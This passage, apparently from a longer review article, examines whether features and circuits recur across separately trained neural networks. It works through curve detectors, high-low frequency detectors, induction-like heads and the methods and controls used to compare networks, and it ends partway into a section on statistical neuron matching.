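# Recurring circuits and attention heads in vision and language models

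## What it means for a mechanism to recur across models

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained neural networks develop the same features and circuits. Features are responses to particular properties of the input, and circuits are computations built out of features. The hypothesis belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network computes its answers by examining its internal parts. Engineers don't specify what a network learns. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough, and two networks trained this way need not end up with the same inner workings. Researchers have nonetheless reported the same parts in many networks, including curve detectors in image classifiers and, in language models, attention heads that continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text.

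Analyzing even one network is slow, so it matters whether the findings apply to others. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's goals, Olah (2023) noted that if features and circuits are universal, effort spent on one model can transfer to others. He thought it likely that universality would hold "to at least some extent". How far it holds depends on what counts as "the same" and on how researchers checked.

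### Convolutional networks and transformers

Nearly all the evidence comes from two kinds of network: convolutional networks, which classify images, and transformers, which underlie present-day language models.

A convolutional network takes in an image as a grid of pixel values. It slides filters, which are small grids of weights, say five by five, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products, and usually replaces negative totals with zero. This produces a new grid, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each layer has many filters and produces many channels. The next layer's filters slide over all of those channels at once, so later layers can respond to more complicated patterns than earlier ones. Because a filter applies the same weights everywhere in the image, interpretability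 researchers usually treat a whole channel as one neuron. InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in much of the early work, has around 10,000 neurons according to Distill, the online journal that published that work.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts the residual stream at that position. Every layer reads the current vector and adds something to it, so the vector at any depth equals the original plus everything that earlier layers added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, explains that this lets researchers ask what a single component contributed. At the end, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model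 is to produce that token next.

Two sorts of component do the writing. MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) transform the vector at each position separately. Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O, for query, key, value and output. Write x for the residual vector at the current position and y for the vector at an earlier one. The head gives the earlier position the score

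(Qx) · (Ky) / √d

where d is the head's internal width, and then converts the scores of all available positions into proportions that add up to one. Those proportions are the head's attention pattern. What the head writes at the current position is the sum of OVy over all those positions, each weighted by its proportion. The weights thus fall into two halves. Q and K set where the head attends, and together they form the QK circuit; O and V set what it writes when it attends there, and form the OV circuit. Two heads can agree in one half and differ in the other, attending to the same words and doing different things with them.

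### Features, circuits and the experiments on them

A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a direction in a layer's activations, responds to. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. Researchers study directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A circuit is a set of components and connections between them that carries out an identifiable computation. The components are mostly neurons in work on image models, and mostly whole attention heads and MLP layers in work on transformers.

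Researchers can form a hypothesis about what a component does by observing it, then test the hypothesis by intervening on it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zero or with an average over many inputs. If the model then fails at a task, the component mattered for that task. Patching tests more specifically what information a component carries. A researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", then repeats the first run but replaces one component's activation with its activation from the second. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carried information about the country. To measure the size of the effect, researchers score the original answer in the normal run, often using the gap between two logits, and subtract the same score in the altered run.

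Researchers usually judge a whole circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is disabled or corrupted. Barez and colleagues also require that removing the circuit impair the behaviour. Few circuits do well on every criterion. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour, and components outside it may still handle unusual inputs or serve as backup.

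A network starts training from random weights, which the computer generates from a number called the random seed. The seed often determines the order of the training data too. Ten models trained with the same recipe but different seeds differ only by chance. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, so a series of checkpoints shows when a component appeared.

### The claim in *Zoom In*

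Olah and colleagues make three central claims in their essay. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and the second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called all three speculative and compared them to the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong statement was worth making even if it might turn out to be wrong.

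"Zoom In" calls its evidence for universality "anecdotal" because the team had not yet put enough work into comparing networks. It reports that a couple of low-level features formed in several architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and residual networks), in models trained on the Places365 image collection instead of ImageNet, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks that the team trained from scratch. For two of these features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, the paper shows examples from four networks side by side. It does not say how many networks the team examined. Distill told readers to treat the whole series, of which the paper is a part, as early-stage exploratory research.

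Earlier studies had found neurons in different networks whose activity was highly correlated, but Olah and colleagues noted that correlated neurons can still represent different features. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would respond to many of the same photographs. For better evidence, researchers would first need to pin down several features and show that those features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. For circuits, they would then need to find matching features across several layers of several models and show that the same structure of weights connects them in each. Olah and colleagues suspected from the existing evidence that the hypothesis was "likely true", but left open whether low-level vision was typical or an exception.

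"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" argues that research on circuits could continue even if universality failed, but that different work would be worth doing. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features for reference. If it mostly failed, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

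### When two circuits count as the same

The word "analogous" in the claim is imprecise. Identical behaviour is not enough to make two mechanisms analogous, as Sun and Toneva (2026) show in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Their task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six procedures for it. Four sort the list and compare the result with the full sequence, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They coded each procedure into a transformer by hand and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models got at least 96% of cases right, despite using different procedures.

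On Sun and Toneva's similarity measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting procedures. Similarity is a matter of degree, so whether an ascending sort and a descending sort count as the same mechanism depends on how finely one describes the algorithm. Sun and Toneva also point to earlier work showing that one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms.

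Mechanisms also can't be matched across models by location alone. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 1 of layer 3 has no particular reason to match the same head in another model, even one trained identically on the same data. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary too, because one could rotate every vector in the stream, adjust the weights to match, and get the same computation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a preprint on small transformers, therefore proposes counting features in two models trained from different random seeds as the same if some rotation aligns them. It also criticizes the original hypothesis for lacking an operational test.

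*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) observes that earlier work on language models often assumed that heads with the same attention pattern in different models were the same kind of head. A shared pattern is evidence about where the heads attend, but not about what they write.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, broke the question into five "axes of correspondence". He borrowed the approach from neurophysiology, where researchers sort cells into types by function, gene expression, timing and connections. The axes, each with an example of the sort of claim it covers:

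- Functional: the components do the same job. "Both models have a head that attends to the previous token."
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training. "The head forms after about two billion tokens in every model."
- Positional: they sit in the same place, either in absolute terms (always layer 3) or relative to the model's depth. "The head is always about halfway up."
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way. "The head always sits one layer above a previous-token head and uses its output."
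- Configurational: they correspond to the same region or geometric structure in the space of weights or activations. "The heads' weights cluster together."

Trott considers function the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and probably the only axis on which they must agree. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence, and disagreement is informative if it corresponds to a known difference between the models.

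Two models can match on some axes and differ on others, as an invented example shows. Suppose two language models both complete "Okafor arrived late. Nobody had warned Okafor. The chair apologised to" with "Okafor". Model A has 12 layers. At the second "Okafor", a head in layer 2 attends back to the first one and writes a mark indicating that the name has occurred before. At the last word of the prompt, a head in layer 5 attends to the marked position and copies the name from there into the prediction. Model B has 24 layers, and its copying head, in layer 10, also depends on a mark at the second "Okafor", but two earlier heads work together to produce it. The first, in layer 3, writes at every position which token came just before. The second, in layer 7, uses this information at the second "Okafor" to look for a position right after an earlier "Okafor", and writes the mark if it finds one.

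The two copying heads match functionally, because ablating either one stops its model from favouring the repeated name. Whether they match in position depends on the measure, since they are in different layers (5 of 12 and 10 of 24) but at the same relative depth. They differ on the relational axis because one depends on a single earlier head and the other on a chain of two, though they would match under a looser description, such as "uses a mark that earlier heads attach to repeated names". A developmental comparison may be impossible, because if model B's makers released only the finished model, nobody outside can tell when its head formed. On the configurational axis, if A's residual stream is 768 numbers wide and B's is 1,024, researchers can't compare the weights entry by entry and first have to choose a way of mapping one space onto the other.

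So one paper could correctly report that the same name-copying head occurs in both models, and another could correctly report that the two models solve the task with different circuits.

### Strong and weak universality

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish strong from weak universality. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. If Models A and B were trained similarly, they count against the strong claim and are what we would expect under the weak one.

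Chughtai and colleagues had a task on which they could tell the two apart exactly. They trained small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group, and the simplest instance is addition on a clock face with 113 hours. To add a and b, a network turns a into a rotation by the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k, and b into a rotation by 2πkb/113. Combining the two rotations adds the angles. For each possible answer c, the network then computes a score proportional to

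cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is largest when c is the correct sum. Any k from 1 to 56 gives a different working version of the method, and a network can use several at once. For more complicated groups, families of matrices, which mathematicians call irreducible representations, take the place of the rotations. Each family gives its own circuit.

Every network Chughtai and colleagues analysed used this algorithm, across seven groups, two architectures and four seeds for each combination. Ablation supported this reading. In one network, removing the part of the activations that held the combined matrix for the main representation raised the loss (the measure of error) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. But the networks differed in which representations they learned, even when the researchers trained one architecture 50 times on the group of rearrangements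 of five objects and changed only the seed. Most often a network learned two representations, typically the same two, but some learned more, and three others each appeared in multiple runs. The researchers concluded that the evidence favoured weak universality and went against strong universality. These were toy networks trained on a task with many equally valid solutions, and the researchers did not test whether the result extends to larger models doing practical tasks.

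Reviewers have mostly agreed with Chughtai and colleagues. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) found evidence for weak universality but not for strong, relying largely on their study, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) called the results on circuits mixed. Two years later, Barez and colleagues also judged weak universality the better supported, but they define the two forms differently. For them, strong universality means that models' internal representations converge on a shared canonical form, and they count recurring features and circuits as evidence for the weak form. Under Chughtai and colleagues' definition, a circuit that recurred in every similarly trained model would be evidence for the strong form. That definition is more useful for heads and circuits because it concerns whether the parts themselves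 recur.

### Four questions for any report of recurrence

A report that a mechanism recurs across models can be based on anything from a brief look at three networks to a measured comparison of dozens. Four questions help distinguish these reports.

1. How many models, and who chose them? Laboratories train and release models for their own scientific or commercial reasons, so the available ones, as Trott notes, are not a representative sample of the models that could exist. Five sizes from one model family also share an architecture and a training recipe, and a head that turns up in all five has passed an easier test than one that turns up in five unrelated models. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picked examples and unreported failures among the field's standing problems.

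2. What test decided that the component was there? Researchers have inspected neurons by eye, correlated activations, scored attention patterns, read weights, and ablated or patched components. These methods don't bear on the same axes. A high attention score, for instance, establishes where a head attends and leaves open whether the model makes any use of what the head writes.

3. What was the control? A language model has hundreds of heads and an image classifier thousands of neurons, and with that many candidates a few will fit almost any description by chance. A match means more if the researchers ran the same search on an untrained network, or ablated an equal number of randomly chosen heads, and came up empty. Barez and colleagues complain that many studies skip comparisons of this kind.

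4. Did the researchers measure variation, or only presence? "Every model has one" is compatible with copies that differ in strength, in number, in layer and in what feeds them. Chughtai and colleagues could reject strong universality only because they recorded which representations each of the 50 runs had learned. Had they checked only whether a network used the general algorithm, they would have seen no variation to report.

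## Gabor filters, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, found by inspecting neurons

The filters in the first layer of an image classifier multiply pixel values directly, so a researcher can draw a filter's weights as a small picture and see what it responds to. In networks trained on photographs, many of these pictures show a few parallel stripes, alternately light and dark, that fade out towards the edges. This pattern is a Gabor filter, the least disputed example of a recurring feature. Deeper in the network, the weights act on the outputs of other neurons instead of pixels, so researchers looking for recurring features there had to work much harder to determine what a neuron responds to.

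### Gabor filters in the first layer

A Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped bump. If x and y are distances in pixels from the filter's centre, the weight at each point is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / (2σ²)) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

The cosine produces the stripes. λ is the distance from one light stripe to the next, and θ rotates the whole pattern. The exponential makes the stripes fade, and σ sets how far the pattern extends. A γ below 1 makes the pattern longer along the stripes than across them. ψ slides the stripes sideways. At ψ = 0, a light stripe runs through the centre, and the filter responds best to a thin light line. At ψ = 90°, a border between light and dark runs through the centre, and the filter responds best to an edge.

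For example, when θ = 0, ψ = 0, λ = 6 and σ = 3, the weight along the middle row is 1 at the centre, −0.61 three pixels to either side and +0.14 six pixels out. A thin vertical light line through the centre falls on positive weights and gives a large total. A horizontal light line or an evenly lit patch covers both positive and negative weights, which nearly cancel.

Adding 180° to ψ reverses the sign of every weight. The network replaces negative totals with zero, so a single Gabor filter gives no response to edges at some offsets. The reversed filter responds to exactly those edges. In InceptionV1 and other classifiers, Gabor filters nearly always come in such pairs. Some second-layer neurons add the outputs of both filters in a pair, and so respond to an edge whichever side of it is darker.

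*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which introduced the AlexNet classifier, contains an early and widely reproduced picture of these filters. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square. Some are striped patterns at various orientations and frequencies, and others are coloured blobs. The researchers split the network across two graphics processors and reported that the filters on one were mostly colourless and those on the other mostly coloured in every run, regardless of the random starting weights.

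Two years later Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How Transferable Are Features in Deep Neural Networks?*, described Gabor-like filters and colour blobs as common to many networks trained on natural images, across different datasets and training objectives. In their own experiment, they trained one network on half of ImageNet's categories, copied its first layers into a second network, and trained the rest of the second network on the other half. Copying the first two layers barely reduced accuracy, so those layers were not specific to the categories they were trained on.

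According to the same paper, the filters are so common that researchers who get anything else suspect a bug or badly chosen settings. That suspicion is good evidence that Gabor filters appear often, but it also creates a selection effect, because a researcher who sees an odd first layer is likely to fix the training run instead of publishing the network. The filters will therefore be somewhat more common in published networks than in all trained networks.

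The copies also vary in quality. The first-layer filters in the original InceptionV1 are rather messy. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) instead illustrates the filters with a version of InceptionV1 from the TF-Slim library, because its weights are cleaner. The paper attributes the difference to batch normalization, a later technique that rescales activations during training. Neither of the two early papers fitted the Gabor formula to its filters, and people judging small pictures by eye can overlook a lot of mess.

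### Tests on a single curve detector

Most researchers accept that networks contain edge detectors. But when the Circuits team, which published "Zoom In", began publishing on curve detectors in 2020, many doubted that neurons beyond the first layer or two detect anything a person could name. Some thought networks rely mainly on texture. Curves made a good test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw by computer.

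The curve detectors are ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1, and each prefers curves of a different orientation. According to Olah and colleagues, they respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. The team wanted to show that curves themselves make these neurons fire, that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve and hardly anything else, and that together they cover all orientations. It did much of the manual work on one neuron, number 379 in the layer, or 3b:379.

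One test was feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen neuron fire more strongly. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the image is evidence of what causes the neuron to fire, not only of what correlates with its firing. For 3b:379 and its siblings, the procedure produced curves, even when the team added a term that rewarded variety among the images. The images also contain short lines perpendicular to the curve, which the team called "combing" and could not fully explain.

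An image built to excite a neuron as much as possible may reveal little about what the neuron does on ordinary photographs. Across the training images, 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases. The photographs that excite it most include many clocks, so the team used attribution to check whether it was a clock detector. They multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379 to get its exact contribution to 3b:379's total input. They then turned these contributions into an image, which showed that they came from the curves.

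Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, then labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on each. He sorted them into curves in roughly the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and unrelated images. The team had drawn equal numbers of patches from each band of activation so that both strong and weak responses were well represented. The labels separated well by activation, and curves in roughly the right orientation produced the strongest responses.

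Strong responses are extremely rare, and when 3b:379 fires at all, it usually fires weakly, so the team weighted each activation by its size. For example, if a neuron fires ten times with strength 10 and once with strength 200, the single strong response supplies 200 of the total 300. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of what 3b:379 passes on to later layers.

The other 45% came from patches that a person had not labelled as matching curves. The team blamed labelling errors and noisy images, and attribution showed faint curves in many of the patches labelled unrelated. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, which made subtle ones hard to judge. This explanation is plausible, but the people who decided that the attribution images contained faint curves were expecting to find them, whereas the 55% figure came from a blind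 procedure.

Computer-drawn stimuli gave cleaner results because the team could vary one property at a time. Simple curves of the right orientation and radius raised the neuron's activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Straight edges in a narrow band of orientations partly excited the neuron, as expected if a straight edge is a curve of infinite radius, and angles excited it less as their corners became sharper. Changes that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so the detector is sensitive to more than the curve's shape.

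To test the whole family, the team rotated photographs that excited one of the neurons. As the first neuron's response fell, the response of the next one rose. The team also plotted each neuron's response around a dial and called this a radial tuning curve. The ten neurons cover most of the dial, but leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The gaps exist partly because the layer also contains "double curve" detectors, each of which responds to two quite different orientations.

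### How earlier neurons produce a curve detector

Three of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues give for curve detectors concern the neurons' weights rather than their responses. They reason that if a neuron really detects curves, its incoming connections should implement a sensible method for detecting them.

Curve detection starts with Gabor filters. Neurons in the second layer combine them into edge detectors that tolerate small shifts in position. The third layer combines these edge detectors into line detectors and very small curve detectors. The fourth layer, mixed3a, contains larger curve detectors that also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The curve detectors in mixed3b take most of their input from the mixed3a curve detectors and from line detectors, and they lack this unwanted response.

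A five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a late one of the same orientation, and the positive weights lie along a curve. The late detector therefore gets the most input when short curves appear all along this larger curve, each roughly tangent to it. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. When the early and late detectors differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are stronger on the side of the curve where their orientations agree better. These grids slightly simplify the real connection, which passes through an intermediate step that sets negative values to zero. The team ignored that step when multiplying the weights together.

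Turning a late curve detector by 90 degrees also turns its grid of weights by 90 degrees. Olah and colleagues show this in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* with the connections among four early and four late detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. They picked these four because the pattern is especially clean in them, so the example gives little evidence of how tidy the other six are.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account of the algorithm by using it to build curve detectors by hand. They wrote a short program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying values from InceptionV1. They then showed the same drawn curves to both networks. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-made neurons responded approximately as the trained ones do, though they handled colours and textures less well.

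The reconstruction is stronger evidence than a diagram of selected weights, since a detector based on a misunderstanding of the main steps probably wouldn't have worked. It shows that the described algorithm is enough to detect curves, but it can't show that InceptionV1 does nothing else, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. It also doesn't show whether another classifier builds its curve detectors in the same way.

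### High-low frequency detectors

Someone designing a vision system might well have thought to include curve detectors, and physiologists had already found similar cells in animals, but high-low frequency detectors were a surprise. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond when one side of their field of view contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency).

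Typical photographs that excite high-low frequency detectors show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the metal lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But one of the neurons also fires at the border between a music player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, two surfaces of the same object. So the neurons detect a change in frequency, which often but not always coincides with the edge of an object. Schubert and colleagues confirmed this with drawn patterns, varying the orientation of the border and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

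A network could build a high-low frequency detector in at least two ways. It could first detect high and low frequencies regardless of direction, then arrange the two side by side. Or it could start from neurons that already respond to directional changes in texture and refine those. Schubert and colleagues looked at the weights to see which way InceptionV1 does it. They noticed that the neurons feeding the detectors fell into two clusters, which were the same for all the detectors.

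To check this by calculation, they factorized the weights. Write W(c, p) for the weight from input neuron c, at position p, to one of the detectors. They approximated it as

W(c, p) ≈ h(c) · S(p) + l(c) · T(p)

The lists h and l contain non-negative values for how strongly each input neuron belongs to the first or second group. S and T are maps of where each group excites the detector (positive values) or inhibits it (negative values). All detectors share the same groups, but each has its own pair of maps. A factorization like this always returns two groups, so the result is informative only if the groups are meaningful.

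Schubert and colleagues showed the two groups of input neurons drawn textures of a single frequency. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation. Almost everywhere the high-frequency group excited a detector, the low-frequency group inhibited it. The maps of these weights rotated from one detector to the next. These results agree with those of the first method, with minor exceptions. For example, one input neuron responds to texture contrast in a particular direction, but it is weighted like a high-frequency neuron.

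InceptionV1's architecture may have helped make the result so clean. The connections into mixed3a pass through a narrow bottleneck, which already forces the network to compress many inputs into few, much as the factorization does.

The next layer, mixed3b, uses high-low frequency detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty neurons there with the largest total weights from these detectors, eight help detect boundaries, combining the change in frequency with edges and changes in colour. A vertical boundary detector, for example, has strong positive weights both from detectors that respond to detail on the left and from those that respond to detail on the right, since either arrangement suggests that one object has ended. Negative weights help to mark regions where an object continues without a break.

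### How the team compared networks

This evidence shows fairly convincingly what certain neurons do in one network. There is much less evidence that other networks contain the same neurons, and it differs between the two features. The table lists the networks for which the team published an example.

| Network | Curve detectors shown | High-low detectors shown | High-low weights factorized |
|---|---|---|---|
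| InceptionV1 | yes | yes | yes |
| AlexNet | yes | yes | yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | yes | yes | yes (TF-Slim version) |
| VGG19 | yes | yes | no |
| InceptionV4 | no | yes | no |
| InceptionV3 | no | no | yes (TF-Slim version) |
| AlexNet trained on Places | no | three candidates | no |

For curve detectors, the comparison between models consists of side-by-side images in "Zoom In" and a statement by Olah and colleagues that every non-trivial vision model they had carefully examined contains them. The hand labelling, drawn stimuli and weight analysis all concerned InceptionV1. The team had planned three articles on curve detectors, covering behaviour, circuits and a comparison between models, but Distill's list of articles in the series includes only the first two.

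Schubert and colleagues compared high-low frequency detectors across networks, showing single neurons from AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 next to the "most similar" neurons from InceptionV1. They found that each network has its own family of detectors covering all orientations, though the exact orientations vary. The detectors are 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and 33% of the way through the two Inception networks, measured as the layer's index divided by the number of layers. They also found three candidate detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, for frequency changes from bottom to top, left to right and top to bottom.

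The agreement in depth is interesting but easy to overrate. InceptionV1 also has larger high-low frequency detectors two layers after mixed3a, so the feature appears at more than one depth even in that network. The article also does not report which layers the team searched in the other networks. If the team started about a third of the way through because InceptionV1 had the detectors there, some of the agreement resulted from where they looked.

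For high-low frequency detectors, the team compared weights as well as responses. It repeated the factorization in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and each time got one high-frequency and one low-frequency group, again with nearly opposite maps. These networks lack InceptionV1's bottleneck, so the bottleneck can't be the whole explanation. The result wasn't guaranteed, since a network could have built its detectors from inputs that were already directional. Apart from InceptionV1, only AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 appear in both comparisons. The article shows matching neurons from InceptionV4 but doesn't factorize their weights, and it factorizes weights from InceptionV3 without showing the neurons. In the networks other than InceptionV1, the team identified the two groups from feature visualizations and did not repeat the test with drawn textures.

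The researchers who proposed the feature also matched the neurons across networks. They chose the networks, all well-known classifiers, and judged similarity by looking at images whose origin they knew. They reported no measure of similarity and no threshold for a match. Cammarata's labelling of 3b:379 was blind, but nobody ran a blind test across networks, for instance by mixing visualizations from several classifiers with those of unrelated neurons and asking someone else to pick out the high-low frequency detectors.

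The team also had no chance baseline, such as the same search in an untrained network, even though mixed3a alone has 256 neurons that could match. It never listed the networks it examined, so the four with high-low frequency detectors could be four out of four or four out of ten. The matches in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 are unlikely to be luck, because the feature is so unusual and comes in families at all orientations. But how common it is among image classifiers in general remains unknown.

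In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*, Olah and colleagues ran a different check by training a network loosely based on InceptionV1. Its architecture forced half of the neurons to exist in 16 rotated copies and made the other half insensitive to rotation. They called its accuracy "abysmal", which they attributed to not having tuned it. The layer corresponding to mixed3b still learned curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parted fur, which they regard as a successful prediction. Since the rotated copies were built in, the new evidence is that training again produced a curve as one of the copied patterns.

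*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) trained probes, small classifiers that detect a concept from one layer's activations, whereas the Circuits team had inspected neurons by eye. Probes for the high-low frequency pattern were most accurate at intermediate layers and comparatively poor at the earliest and latest ones, while probes for snakes kept improving with depth. The high-low frequency result agrees with where Schubert and colleagues found their neurons. A probe can combine many neurons, though, so its success doesn't show that any single neuron is a high-low frequency detector.

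### The missing curve detectors

Comparing networks neuron by neuron assumes that each feature has a neuron to itself. The gaps in the ring of curve detectors gave some reason to doubt this. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing orientations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions. If x is the list of a layer's activations, the autoencoder approximates it as

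x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction and each f says how strongly that direction is present. Training penalizes the sum of the f values, so most are zero for any given image. There can be many more directions than neurons. In mixed3b, Gorton used eight times as many, and worked only on the branch of the layer where earlier research had found most of the curve detectors.

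Gorton then tested the resulting features on drawn curves, following the Circuits team's method. Some closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to orientations that had no neuron. The autoencoder also split one of the double curve detectors, neuron 359, mainly into two single-curve features, one for each orientation, and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

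Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, and doesn't claim to have shown systematically that they are typical. It also covers only InceptionV1. Still, it matters when comparing neurons, because a researcher who finds no neuron for a certain orientation can't conclude that the network fails to represent it. The information may be spread over several neurons.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, argues that even Gorton's features are parts of larger structures. Its method replaces single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on together, so that one block can represent a quantity that varies continuously. One block in InceptionV1 stayed active for curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve rotates through a full turn, the block's output traces a closed loop, which the paper breaks down into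 waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more per turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The second wave has the same value when the curve is turned by 180 degrees, and the paper links it to families of neurons that respond alike to both orientations.

On this account, the number of curve detectors depends largely on the tool. The neurons divide the circle of orientations coarsely, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder divides it more finely. Fel and colleagues attribute the multiple detectors to the method rather than the network. If they are right, a classifier with ten curve neurons and one with fourteen may contain the same feature, and researchers should compare the circles rather than the neurons. Fel and colleagues gave their block 16 dimensions, many more than a circle needs, and report a comparison with a random baseline to show that the extra dimensions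 alone don't explain the waves. They did not look for the curve circle in a second classifier.

### Curve features in vision transformers

The Circuits team compared only convolutional networks. A vision transformer has a substantially different architecture. It cuts an image into square patches, treats each patch as a token, and has no filters sliding over the image in its later layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looked for curve detectors in one.

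The study trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of three vision transformers and had people annotate about 6,600 of the resulting features. In the second layer of one model, a transformer trained on labelled images, the researchers found features that respond to curves. They measured these features with the same radial tuning curves that the Circuits team had used. Each feature responded to a particular range of angles, and together they covered the full circle. For this model at least, the evidence of recurrence comes from measured responses to controlled stimuli. However, the early layers differ in some ways from those of a convolutional network. For example, one feature for L-shaped corners responds only when the corner fits entirely inside one of the patches into which the model divides the image.

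The researchers also traced which earlier features contribute to a detector for the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features contributed to a line detector, line detectors to a simple curve detector, and curve and line detectors to the upper-half detector. They call this mechanistically similar to InceptionV1, where the same sequence occurs. To check their tracing method more generally, they used it to find circuits for the model's class predictions on 1,500 images. These circuits scored 94% on faithfulness, compared with 30% for circuits of randomly chosen features. They did not report such a control for the curve circuit.

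The circuits in InceptionV1 and the transformer are similar in the order of their steps. To keep the transformer circuits small, the researchers averaged each feature's activation over all the patches in an image, which discards its location in the image. The InceptionV1 circuit is most distinctive in its spatial arrangement, where the positive weights lie along a curve and tangent curves excite the detector at each point. It is not yet known whether anything in the transformer corresponds to that arrangement.

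## Statistical comparisons of many vision networks, and recordings from animals

In most of the comparisons so far, a person decided whether two neurons matched. A computer can instead apply a fixed rule to every neuron in a network, which also shows how many neurons have no match. Some of the studies that do this compare the activity of neurons and others compare the weights of filters, and agreement in one doesn't guarantee agreement in the other.

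### Matching neurons between retrained networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. They removed AlexNet's split across two graphics processors so that any grouping of neurons would come from training and not from the architecture.

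They then recorded the activations of every neuron on ImageNet's validation images. Write X for the activation of a neuron in the first network and Y for that of a neuron in the second. Their correlation is

r = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y)

where E is the average over images and positions, μ is a neuron's mean activation and σ its standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall in step, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Dividing by the standard deviations means that two neurons can match even if one fires much more strongly than the other.

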